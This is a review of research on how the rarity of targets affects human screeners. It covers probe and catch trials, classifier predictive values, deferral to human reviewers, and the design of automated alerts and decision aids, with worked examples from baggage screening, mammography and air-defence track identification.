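Airports already insert false targets into real screening work. Threat image projection, which many countries require, adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was artificial. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that authorities use the system mainly to train and monitor individual screeners, and give more training to those whose monthly results fall below a standard. The system might also raise detection of real threats directly, by making threats seem more common.

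Becker and colleagues tested this idea in the laboratory with probe trials, which are displays that contain a known target, are mixed in with the real displays and are followed by feedback. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among 12 shapes. The control block had 250 real displays, 10% of which contained a target. The other block added 50 displays with feedback, either as scattered probes that all had a target or as a single burst in which half did.

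The scattered probes and the burst both raised the hit rate on real displays, with no statistically significant difference between them. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, with no detectable increase. Students also searched about a quarter of a second longer on average before saying "absent".

How common targets seem depends on how many probes there are. With p for the real prevalence and k for the number of probes per real case,

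apparent prevalence = (p + k)/(1 + k)

In this experiment, p was 0.1 and k was 0.2, so targets appeared in 25% of displays. If only one in 1,000 real cases were a target, a supervisor would need to add about one probe for every three real cases to reach the same 25%. Laboratory experiments with 10% prevalence therefore understate how many probes the method would need in most real screening.

The second experiment tested whether a probe for one target helps people detect another. Students looked for two rare targets at once, a T and an O, each present in 10% of the real displays. The groups differed in how many of the 50 probes showed each target. The effect in the table is the average gain in hit rate over the control block, divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains.

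| Share of probes showing the target | Effect on hits for that target | Reliably above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 | No |
| 20% | 0.25 | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| 50% | 0.70 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.82 | Yes |

The probes didn't help students find a target that never appeared among them, even though students again took longer to say "absent" in the block with probes. A library of projected threats that contains only familiar guns and knives might therefore do little to improve detection of a bomb that looks like neither.

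A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 items, showed where the gain came from. In this experiment, 80% of the probes showed one of the two targets. With probes, hits on real displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that students missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at and failed to recognise didn't change reliably. The number of items they inspected before a correct "absent" answer didn't change reliably either (about 16.5 without probes and 16.8 with them). The probes also changed the order of the search. For roughly the first 12 fixations, students favoured distractors that resembled the frequently probed target.

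Becker and colleagues conclude that probes improve discrimination and don't shift the criterion, partly because false alarms didn't rise. The false alarm data are weaker evidence than they seem, because a criterion shift might have raised false alarms very little. If the rate started at 1%, a pure criterion shift large enough to raise hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise it to only 1.8%, about one more false alarm per student in 120 displays without a target. The eye movements are better evidence, because students looked at more of the targets with probes. In a task with harder distractors, probes could still increase false alarms.

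Godwin and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which frequency affected whether people recognised a T they were looking at but not how soon they looked at it. The results may differ because Godwin and colleagues' participants saw a preview of the coloured target before every display, which would have reminded them what to look for even when it was rare. Becker and colleagues' students saw no preview, although the probes may have served as a reminder.

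A fourth experiment tested whether the feedback on probes was necessary. The results suggest that probes work by making a target seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

### Catch trials against double reading

Chen and Howe tested whether inserted targets could replace a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. With only one first reader per mammogram, each radiologist would have half as many real images to read and could use the time saved for catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target and come with feedback.

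Students took the place of radiologists in simulations of both systems. Real targets appeared on 4% of images, and catch trials raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The students knew about the catch trials, as radiologists would have to. They could also correct their answers, which removed most hasty errors. One or two reviewers then checked the images that a first reader had flagged.

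In the first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably gave a higher hit rate than double reading (odds of 9 to 1), but they probably also gave a higher false alarm rate (6 to 1). The odds that they gave a higher d' were only about 3 to 1. The second experiment used fuzzy ovals, which looked more like tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. Catch trials again probably raised the hit rate (9 to 1), but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the odds of a higher d' fell to 0.85 to 1. Chen and Howe had hoped to proceed to a clinical trial but advised against one.

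The rules for combining opinions differed between the two systems, but they don't explain the extra false alarms. Double reading required any two of three people to report a target. The catch-trial system required the first reader and at least one of two reviewers. If everyone has the same hit rate h and judges independently, double reading catches h²(3 − 2h) of the targets and the catch-trial system catches h²(2 − h), which is always less. With h at 70%, the figures are 78% and 64%. The same formulas apply to false alarms. The catch-trial rule is therefore the stricter one, and the readers must have become more liberal to outweigh it. (Real readers tend to miss the same targets, so independence flatters both systems.)

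Chen and Howe compared catch trials with a second reader, but didn't test one person reading without catch trials. Their results are therefore little help in judging what catch trials would add when one person works alone, as many operators do. The readers were also students, although Chen and Howe saw no reason to expect radiologists to benefit more. The students' false alarm rates were no higher than the roughly 20% that Evans and colleagues had found among radiologists, so the students didn't seem worse at their task. On images as ambiguous as the fuzzy ovals, readers using a more liberal criterion would find additional cancers only by recalling many more healthy women.

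## How a classifier changes the mix of cases an operator sees

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far searched an unsorted stream, so the proportion of targets they saw was the proportion in the stream. A threat classifier first sorts the operator's tracks into those it flags as hostile and those it doesn't, and hostile tracks are far more common in the flagged group. The prevalence within each group, rather than across the whole stream, should therefore matter to the operator.

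### Predictive values

The positive predictive value of a classifier is the share of its alerts that are true threats. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives both from Bayes's rule for medical screening tests, and the same steps work for tracks. By that rule,

P(hostile given an alert) = P(alert given hostile) × P(hostile) / P(alert)

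Both hostile tracks and other tracks can set off alerts. Let p be the share of tracks that are hostile, D the detection rate (the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags) and F the false-alert rate (the share of other tracks that it flags). Hostile tracks contribute D × p to P(alert) and other tracks contribute F × (1 − p), which gives

positive predictive value = D × p / [D × p + F × (1 − p)]

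The classifier leaves 1 − F of the other tracks unflagged, and 1 − D of the hostile ones. By the same reasoning,

negative predictive value = (1 − F) × (1 − p) / [(1 − F) × (1 − p) + (1 − D) × p]

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of non-hostile tracks. It sorts 10,000 tracks in a quiet sector, where 1% are hostile, and 10,000 in a battle, where 60% are.

| | Quiet sector (1% hostile) | Battle (60% hostile) |
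|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 6,000 |
| Alerts | 590 | 5,900 |
| True alerts | 95 (16%) | 5,700 (97%) |
| False alerts | 495 (84%) | 200 (3%) |
| Unflagged tracks | 9,410 | 4,100 |
| Hostile tracks among the unflagged | 5 (0.05%) | 300 (7%) |

With the same classifier, about five in six alerts are false in the quiet sector, compared with about one in 30 in the battle.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the form that *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* uses. An alert multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by D/F, which is 19 here, and no alert multiplies them by (1 − D)/(1 − F), which is 1/19. In the quiet sector the odds start at 1:99, rise to 19:99 after an alert, and fall to 1:1,881 without one.

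In the quiet sector, 16% of alerts are hostile, which is within the range that laboratory experiments on rare targets have covered. The rate among unflagged cases is 0.05%, far below that range.

The example keeps D and F fixed while the mix changes. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, this is safe only if a test's result depends on nothing except whether the condition is present. That assumption is doubtful in air defence, because a war that makes hostile tracks common may also bring jamming, unfamiliar aircraft, and damaged friendly aircraft that no longer identify themselves. The formulas would still hold, but the values of D and F measured in peacetime might no longer apply.

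### The best criterion for each pile

An operator who wants to make the fewest errors should use a different criterion for each pile. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the article *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the formula. It is the familiar ideal criterion, ln(beta)/d', with the prevalence in the pile replacing the prevalence in the stream. For alerts with equal payoffs,

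c = ln[(1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value] / d'

For unflagged tracks, the share that is hostile replaces the positive predictive value. The results below are for an operator with d' = 2.

| Pile | Share hostile | Ideal c | Hostile tracks called hostile | Other tracks called hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sector, alerts | 16% | 0.83 | 54 of 95 | 17 of 495 |
| Quiet sector, unflagged | 0.05% | 3.77 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 9,405 |
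| Battle, alerts | 97% | −1.67 | 5,679 of 5,700 | 150 of 200 |
| Battle, unflagged | 7% | 1.27 | 118 of 300 | 44 of 3,800 |

The same operator would call only about 10 of the quiet sector's 100 hostile tracks hostile without a classifier, compared with 54 with one. The number rises because hostile tracks are common enough among the tracks the classifier flags to justify a much less conservative criterion there.

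The ideal criteria for the two piles are 2.94 apart in both sectors. A change in the overall mix, or in how serious each type of error is, should move both criteria by the same amount. An operator who used a single criterion for everything on the display would be too strict with alerts and too lenient with the rest.

These figures assume that the operator's errors are independent of the classifier's. If both rely on the same faint radar return, a friendly track that misled the classifier will often mislead the operator too, and the operator's check will add less. The figures also treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. That is why, when 97% of alerts are true, the operator in the table does best with a standard so lenient that it confirms three quarters of the false ones. If calling a friendly aircraft hostile could lead to shooting it down, the operator should require much stronger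 evidence before confirming an alert.

### When the target is the classifier's mistake

The calculation above treats a hostile track as the target, but a supervisor often has to find the classifier's errors instead. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this task with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect the system's errors, and response bias is how readily the person reports one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring in the same way and adds that people's beliefs and the perceived drawbacks of stepping in affect how they interpret what they see. Both works offer frameworks without measuring how people perform.

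With this definition of a target, prevalence is the share of the classifier's labels that are wrong. In the 10,000-track example, the classifier makes 500 errors in either sector because it gets 95% of both kinds of track right. In the quiet sector, 495 of those errors are false alerts, and they make up most of the alerts. In the battle, 200 are false alerts, mixed in with 5,700 true ones, and the other 300 are hostile tracks the classifier didn't flag.

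An operator who confirms a false alert has made a false alarm if the targets are hostile tracks, but a miss if the targets are classifier errors. The tendency to raise false alarms when targets are frequent and the tendency to miss rare errors therefore predict the same mistake here, and adding them together would count the same risk twice. When the operator overlooks a hostile track that the classifier did not flag, it is a miss under either definition.

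The operator's definition of the target could still affect the search. An operator who checks alerts for signs that they are wrong, such as a civilian transponder code, may learn that these signs rarely appear and stop looking for them. The operator would then be quitting the search early as well as shifting their criterion, though this is an inference from baggage searches.

A more accurate classifier makes errors less often. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, describes a measure called the number needed to misdiagnose, which is the number of people tested for each wrong result. For the classifier in the example, it is 20 tracks. For one that flagged 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of the others, it would be 100. The measure counts misses and false alarms together, so a supervisor can't use it to decide whether to check the flagged or the unflagged tracks.

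With the better classifier, 40 of the battle's 5,980 alerts are false, or about one in 150. An ideal operator with d' = 2 and equal payoffs would overturn only three of them, compared with 50 of the original 200. The better classifier still reduces the total harm, because the operator confirms 37 false alerts instead of 150, but it leaves the operator with much less to contribute. A supervisor who judged operators by the share of false alerts they caught would see that share fall from 25% to 7%, even if the operators behaved ideally.

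### Systems that test well and then "cry wolf"

Developers and operators can disagree about the same classifier because they look at different numbers. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, written for managers of US defence and homeland security programmes, Cazares (2017) argues that developers care about what share of threats and what share of harmless items cause an alert, whereas operators care about what share of alerts turn out to be true.

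Cazares gives the example of an imaginary air cargo scanner. It checks 10,100 items and flags 90 of the 100 that contain explosives and 500 of the 10,000 that are harmless. The developer sees a detection rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 5%, while the operator sees 590 alerts, of which 500 are false. (The total matches the 590 alerts in the quiet sector by coincidence.) Cazares points out that positive predictive value is often low just because threats are rare, and she advises managers not to reject a system for a low value alone.

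She warns that operators who keep getting false alerts may respond late, ignore the system or switch it off. She gives three cases from press reports. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had turned off the audible alarm on the ship's threat detection system because its beeping bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. The same year, 15 people died in a train collision near Baltimore, and investigators found tape wrapped around a warning whistle in the locomotive's cab. In 2006 controllers at Los Angeles airport silenced a ground radar's alert after it gave a false alarm, and two aircraft nearly collided there two days later.

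Only the Los Angeles case, in Cazares's account, clearly involves a false alert. In the other two, people seem to have disliked the noise. The cases show that crews disable warnings, but they are weak evidence that a low positive predictive value was the reason.

As a remedy, Cazares proposes using two systems in series. A cheap first system picks out suspicious items, and a more capable and expensive second system checks only those.

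| System | Items checked | Threats among them | Alerts | True alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,100 | 100 (1%) | 590 | 90 | 15% |
| Second | 590 | 90 (15%) | 108 | 88 | 81% |

The two together find 88% of the threats, slightly less than the first system alone. Ten of the 12 missed threats never reach the second system, so making that system more accurate can't recover them. Cazares leaves managers to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

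She suggests that the second system's higher predictive value may come from its better technology or from the higher share of threats in the items it receives. Her numbers are strong evidence that it comes mainly from the share of threats. If the second system screened all 10,100 items with the same detection and false-alert rates, only about 20% of its alerts would be true. A second system no better than the first would still reach 76% on the items it receives, if its errors were independent of the first one's.

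This remedy is less effective if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. Balayla notes that repeating the same test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends a different kind of test for the second stage. In the extreme case, a second system that made all the same mistakes as the first would confirm all 590 alerts and leave the positive predictive value at 15%.

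The remedy also changes the operator's task. Threats make up 15% of the first system's alerts. After the second system re-sorts those alerts, 81% are threats and only 20 false alerts remain. The operator has fewer needless alerts to check but more reason to confirm each one. This effect is an inference from the experiments on frequent targets, and Cazares doesn't discuss it.

In an endnote, she mentions the opposite problem, that negative predictive value tends to be poor when threats are common, but she doesn't discuss it in detail because it is less frequent in defence and security. The problem arises in the battle example, where 7% of the tracks without an alert are hostile. A crew that had learned in peacetime to trust the absence of an alert would be wrong to do so in that battle.

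#### Testing at one mix and working at another

Testing a classifier on a realistic stream requires many items, because most contain no threat. Cazares recommends testing on a set in which half the items are threats, measuring the detection and false-alert rates, and then calculating the predictive values for the prevalence expected in the field. With the classifier from the 10,000-track example, 95% of alerts in such a test would be true. For the quiet sector, where threats are rarer, the calculation would give the correct figure of 16%.

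The formula works for a classifier if its hit and false alarm rates don't depend on the mix, but not for a person, whose rates change with prevalence. Suppose a test measures an operator and a classifier together with half the tracks hostile. Using the operator's rates from that test in the formula with p = 0.01 would probably overstate how many hostile tracks the operator will catch on a quiet watch. A supervisor would have to test the operator at the mix found in the field, or at least measure how far the operator's criterion moves.

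Predictive values also require separate items to count, which Chan and Chan's continuous displays lacked. Cazares raises the same problem for a sensor used to detect bombs buried under a road, where the false-alert rate and the negative predictive value are undefined. She recommends counting false alerts per hour, per square metre or per metre of road instead. Software that labels radar tracks avoids the problem because each track is a separate item. But a hostile aircraft that the radar never turned into a track isn't counted, so no predictive value accounts for it.

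Even good predictive values don't measure all of the operator's experience. In an earlier version of the paper, Cazares (2015) also suggests having operators rate the system's usability and their own workload soon after using it in realistic conditions.

### Cases that the classifier hands over

Some classifiers label the cases they are confident about and pass the rest to an operator, which is called deferral. The operator then sees the cases that are difficult for the classifier. In a typical method, the developer chooses the coverage, which is the share of cases that the classifier labels alone. At 90% coverage, the operator labels the remaining 10%.

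*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical model of a classifier that defers some cases to a person. One function labels a case and another decides whether to defer it, and both are trained to minimize the errors that the person and the software make together. The person may have information that the classifier lacks. But the model assumes that the person gives the same answer to the same case whatever other cases the software defers. Research on prevalence effects makes that assumption doubtful, because people's answers can change with how often targets appear.

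Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested it in two steps. They first examined which cases three deferral methods hand over:

- **Selective Prediction** defers a case when the classifier's highest predicted probability is low.
- **Compare Confidence** also trains a model of human error, and defers when the classifier's confidence is low relative to that model's.
- **Realizable Surrogate**, the method from *Who Should Predict?*, trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

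In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods should defer about a tenth of all cases, but they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. A classifier trained on few examples of a class tends to give cases from that class lower confidence scores.

Pesenti and colleagues then removed examples of one class from the training data for other tasks and retrained the classifiers. For images of galaxies, the share of deferred cases from the class they had made rare rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with Compare Confidence. For tweets classified as hate speech, offensive language or neither, it rose from about half to between 90% and 93% with all three methods. For photographs of ten kinds of object, it rose from about 6% to about 30%.

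A classifier can defer too many cases of a rare class without making that class common in the deferred pile. If the rare class had the same 3.2% share of the test X-rays as of the training images, it made up only about 12 to 16% of the deferred pile. When 1% of tracks are hostile and the classifier defers 10% of all tracks, at most a tenth of the deferred tracks can be hostile, even if it defers every hostile one. In the other tasks, the class reached 90% of the pile because Pesenti and colleagues manipulated the training data, and it must still have made up at least 9% of the cases to be sorted. The matching danger in air defence is that a classifier trained in peacetime is then used in a war, when the unfamiliar class is suddenly common.

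### What people do with a lopsided pile

In the second step, 226 people recruited online each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. They read that an AI model had referred these cases to a person. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images for one group, 50% for another and 10% for the third. All three groups saw images from the same two pools, from which Pesenti and colleagues had removed poor and atypical images. Participants read definitions, saw six examples of each kind and did four practice trials. Nobody told them the mix, and they got no feedback.

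Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common in their set. The table shows the published accuracy on smooth galaxies. The accuracy on non-smooth galaxies is calculated from the published group averages and odds ratios, and the last three columns are calculated from the two accuracies, with "smooth" as the target.

| Smooth galaxies in the pile | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | "Smooth" answers | d' | c |
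|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 65% | 39% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 72% | 78% | 47% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 57% | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Sensitivity differed little between the groups, but the criterion shifted in the opposite direction from an ideal observer's. With 90% smooth galaxies and d' = 1.4, the ideal c is about −1.6. Participants who saw this mix were more reluctant to say "smooth" than the balanced group.

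The overall effect on accuracy depends on how the two kinds of galaxy are weighted. The main statistical model weighted them equally, so gains on the rare kind offset losses on the common kind, and the mix had no significant effect (p = 0.74). But most galaxies in an unbalanced set are of the common kind. Over all 150 images, accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the two unbalanced groups, a significant difference in a further model that ignored the kind of galaxy (p = 0.007). A developer who had measured human accuracy on a balanced set would expect about 38 errors in 150 images, but would get more than 50 with an unbalanced set.

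Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the test-taker's effect, known from research on examinations, could explain this. Students who have marked "B" several times in a row start to doubt themselves because they expect a mix of answers, and they change some right answers to wrong ones. Participants may also have expected a mix, with both kinds of galaxy appearing about equally often. The equal numbers of examples could have encouraged this expectation, though the study didn't test it.

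The share of "smooth" answers is consistent with this explanation. If the lopsided groups had used the balanced group's criterion, they would have said "smooth" on 67% and 27% of trials. They said it on 57% and 39%, closer to half in both cases.

Pesenti and colleagues also report a more direct test, which they describe as exploratory. They looked at trials where participants switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, but not the balanced group, a switch was less likely to be correct after a long run of identical answers.

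This decline is poor evidence for the test-taker's effect, because it would happen even if people judged each galaxy separately and ignored runs. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, a long run is usually a run of "smooth", so the change that ends it is usually to "non-smooth". Only about 20% of that group's "non-smooth" answers were right, because non-smooth galaxies were so rare, compared with nearly 98% of its "smooth" answers. If people had the accuracies in the table and no memory of earlier answers, changes would be right 59% of the time after a single answer and 39% of the time after a run of five. In the balanced group, both kinds of answer were right about three quarters of the time, so the length of the run would make almost no difference.

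The results also resemble prevalence-induced concept change, because participants called more of the non-smooth galaxies smooth when smooth ones were rare. Lyu and colleagues explain this widening by suggesting that people try to keep up their usual share of "yes" answers, which is close to the test-taker's effect. The main difference is that people in the dot and shape experiments could learn what share to expect from the early trials, while the galaxy groups saw a single mix from the start and must have brought their expectation with them. Levari and colleagues favour the explanation that people compare each item with recent ones, which could produce the same pattern. Accuracy didn't change reliably between the first, second and third sets of 50 images, so whatever caused the shift acted early.

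The participants in the galaxy study had no feedback, so its results don't contradict the experiments in which people with feedback favoured the common answer. A person who learned the correct answer for each deferred case might make the opposite error and miss the rare kind. The study shows how an uneven mix of cases affects people who don't know it is uneven. It can't show whether deferral itself affected anyone, because no group judged the same images without hearing about an AI model.

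Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, and building deferral methods that account for how human accuracy changes with the mix, but they tested neither idea. A general warning may not be enough, since a vague but truthful briefing failed to correct the trainee firefighters' expectations. The software can count the cases it defers, but it can't determine their true mix, because it deferred them when it was unsure how to classify them. Someone would first have to check a sample of the deferred cases to estimate the mix.

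## Experiments on people working with automated aids

A crew that knows its tracks are mostly friendly still has to work out how far to move its criterion. An aid can do this calculation and include the base rate in its advice. Experiments have tested how far people follow such aids, and how they use simpler ones that only raise alerts.

### Aids that include the base rate

The experiment closest to military identification is *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement* (2024), funded by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Participants identified signals by combining several cues, shown as readings on visual scales. In one condition they saw a single set of readings on each trial, and in others the readings changed as they watched. Some kinds of signal were more common than others, so participants needed a biased criterion to maximize accuracy.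 They worked either alone or with an aid that combined the cues and base rates in the statistically ideal way.

An aid can combine the base rate with new readings by multiplying odds. Suppose 10% of contacts are hostile, so the odds are 1:9. The aid then receives three independent readings, which a hostile contact is four times, three times and half as likely to produce as a friendly one. Multiplying the odds by 4, 3 and ½ gives 6:9, so the aid reports a 40% chance that the contact is hostile.

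The aid moved participants' criteria towards the ideal, which unaided people usually fall short of. It also helped them combine readings that changed over time. Participants still performed below the ideal, probably because they overruled the aid when they shouldn't have. The aid had already combined all the evidence on the scales, and they could have copied its answer.

In *Numerical versus graphical aids for decision-making in a multi-cue signal identification task*, Szulc and Fletcher (2024) gave 30 people a similar task with three changing gauges. Each person worked without help, with a numerical aid and with a graphical one. Both aids raised sensitivity and trust and lowered workload. People answered faster when a signal wasn't hostile, especially with the graphical aid. Szulc and Fletcher see faster answers as an advantage in tactical work, though a quick "not hostile" helps only when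 the aid is right.

An aid that assumes an outdated base rate will often be wrong. In the example above, if half of all contacts became hostile, the same readings would mean an 86% chance of a hostile contact, but an aid that still assumed 10% would report 40%. Operators could also count the base rate twice, for example by lowering the aid's 40% to about 7% because hostile contacts are rare. Both errors follow from the arithmetic, but it isn't clear how often people would make them.

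Other aids do not include the base rate. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people judge quickly whether a bar was short or long. Short and long bars were equally common in one condition, and one kind was rare in another. People saw a line marking the cut-off between short and long, an automated aid's answer, both, or neither. They completed at least 800 trials, with feedback after each one.

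Both kinds of support raised sensitivity, but after accounting for response times, people worked less efficiently with the automated aid than without it. Gabriel Tillman, who reviewed the manuscript, noted that automated support hadn't removed people's response biases. So if people missed the rare kind less often, it was probably because they could tell the bars apart better, not because they were more willing to report it. The results also depended strongly on the order in which people used the displays, which makes it hard to recommend one design over another.

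Someone who followed only the line would have been right on 96% of easy bars and 68% of difficult ones. If the line errs equally often in both directions, a person who never reported the rare kind would do better than 68% whenever that kind made up less than 32% of trials. A neutral cut-off on a display can therefore be a poor guide for someone trying to minimize total errors.

### Cues, alerts and silence

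False cues can cancel the benefit of an aid. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), a US Air Force study, 12 observers looked for a mobile missile launcher in airborne radar images. Every image contained one launcher and two support vehicles. Observers saw each of 180 images twice, once with four boxes marking possible targets and once without boxes. The boxes made them more confident but no faster and no more accurate. When all four boxes were wrong, observers did worse than they did without boxes.

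An earlier radar experiment may explain the lack of benefit. As See and colleagues describe it, Jauer, Quinn and colleagues (1986) found that operators picked the right target 67% of the time without an aid, and also 67% of the time with an aid that made three false cues per image. Accuracy rose to 90% with one false cue per image and 93% with none. Each image in the 1997 study had four boxes and one launcher, so at least three boxes were false cues, the number at which the earlier aid gave no benefit. But every image in the 1997 study contained a target, so its results concern where people look, not how readily they report a target.

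Users of an aid that raises alerts get information from its silence as well as from its alerts. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert and "reliance" to mean taking no action when the aid is silent. False alerts should mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert may not mean a target is present. Missed targets should mainly reduce reliance, as people learn that there may be a target even when the aid is silent.

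Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, measured both in an experiment with 60 students. The students used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair and had to report any person who appeared in any of four photographs from simulated drones. They could see the display for only one task at a time. A detector announced "Danger" when it found a person and otherwise stayed silent. Threats appeared on 30% of trials, and each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

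Compliance was the share of alerts that students reported without opening the photographs. Reliance was the share of trials without an alert on which they neither opened the photographs nor reported a threat. Averaged across the published group figures, compliance was 28% and reliance 56% with the less reliable detector, which made 11 false alerts and missed two threats. With the more reliable detector, which made four false alerts and missed one threat, the averages were 54% and 77%. Both rose, as expected, but the more reliable detector made fewer errors of both kinds, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of error reduced which behaviour.

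A 2009 experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante provides better evidence for the link between misses and reliance. People relied less on an aid when it was prone to misses, according to Swanson's (2010) account of the experiment in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*. For false alerts, Swanson gives the example of smoke detectors, which people come to ignore because even a little smoke sets them off.

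In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people tried to find which of six simulated ships was hostile while an imperfect aid highlighted the most likely one. They often complied with its advice, which helps only when the highlighted ship is hostile. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same person, in some conditions after learning an earlier identity decision. The earlier decision biased their answers, but their sensitivity didn't differ detectably between conditions. Such advice can shift the criterion much as a base rate does.

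### What to tell operators about an aid

Du and colleagues also tested what operators should know about an aid's accuracy. They told one group of students how often the detector was right overall, another its positive and negative predictive values, and the last its hit rate and correct rejection rate. Students practised calculating their group's figures until they got them right, but nobody told them that threats appeared on 30% of trials.

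| Figures given to students | Compliance | Reliance | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable: 74% correct overall | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Less reliable: 54% of alerts true, 92% of silences safe | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Less reliable: 87% hits, 69% correct rejections | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |
| More reliable: 90% correct overall | 58% | 80% | 12.2 |
| More reliable: 78% of alerts true, 97% of silences safe | 48% | 91% | 12.2 |
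| More reliable: 93% hits, 89% correct rejections | 55% | 60% | 11.4 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied on the aid's silence more than the other two groups did. Compliance, trust and the accuracy of threat reports didn't differ reliably between groups. Students who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest total scores, because they kept leaving the tracking task to check photographs.

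Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as ideal rates of behaviour, so by their standard students should trust 92% of silences when 92% are safe. That is matching, which isn't the best policy here either. A correct threat decision earned at most five points, so with the less reliable detector, checking could add an average of at most 0.4 points after a silence and 2.3 after an alert. A rough comparison of the two sets of trials suggests that each check lowered the tracking score by about four points. Students would therefore have done best never to check, although an operator facing a missile would have very different stakes. After a silence, the students who knew the predictive values came closest to never checking.

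The good result for overall accuracy may not carry over to rare threats. If 2% of cases are threats, a device that never raises an alert is right 98% of the time. The same problem affects a rule that Swanson takes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), that an aid less than 70% reliable is worse than no aid. This measure of reliability combines hits and correct rejections, so when targets are rare, an aid can exceed 70% without finding any of them.

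Operators need to know an aid's predictive values, but these change when the mix of cases changes. Du and colleagues describe a combat identification experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which such a change would matter. Participants had to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones with an aid whose output was either "friendly" or "unknown". "Friendly" was always right, but an "unknown" soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The researchers told half the participants the aid's positive predictive value, which positively influenced their trust and reliance.

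Suppose the aid recognises 80% of friendly soldiers and labels everyone else "unknown", and there are no neutral soldiers. If 50 of 100 soldiers are hostile, 60 are labelled "unknown", and 50 of those (83%) are hostile. If only ten are hostile, 28 are labelled "unknown", and ten of those (36%) are hostile. A display that still showed 83% after the enemy had withdrawn would encourage operators to shoot at friendly soldiers.

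How a display presents the figures can also matter. Du and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the likelihood as either a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, and either together with the aid's answer or separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately, and told friend from foe better, with the mesh and with the combined display. But Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found that rings showing how likely a sonar return was to be a target did not help people tell targets from noise.

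*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley) also found that changing how an aid displayed its evidence did not change how much people depended on it. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) found that more explanation can even make decisions worse. The evidence for giving operators predictive values is stronger than the evidence for any particular display or for giving them more information in general.

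#### Alarms that show degrees of confidence

Some aids indicate a confidence level for each case. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with 18 graduate students searching subway baggage, with a forbidden item in 30% of bags. A simple alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The aids were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, and students knew which to expect.

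At 90% accuracy, the graded messages divided every 100 bags like this:

| Message | Bags | Bags with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| Warning | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Safe | 57 | 1 (2%) |

The graded alarm gives all the information the simple one does and more, so an ideal user should do at least as well with it. With the 90% accurate aid, however, the students' d' averaged 1.87 with the graded alarm, while the same students averaged about 2.8 with the simple one. The aid alone had a d' of 2.56. At 70% and 80% accuracy, the type of alarm made no reliable difference.

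Each accuracy group had only six students. Zhou excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid, which makes the participants look better in any comparison with the aid alone. No group searched without an aid, so the experiment can't show whether aids reduced misses or raised false alarms compared with unaided search.

In another condition, the aid hid every bag it classified as safe, so students could not find the targets it missed. At 70% accuracy, the aid would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items, and students considered this arrangement unacceptable. At 90% accuracy, it would hide three, and students gave this arrangement their highest trust ratings.

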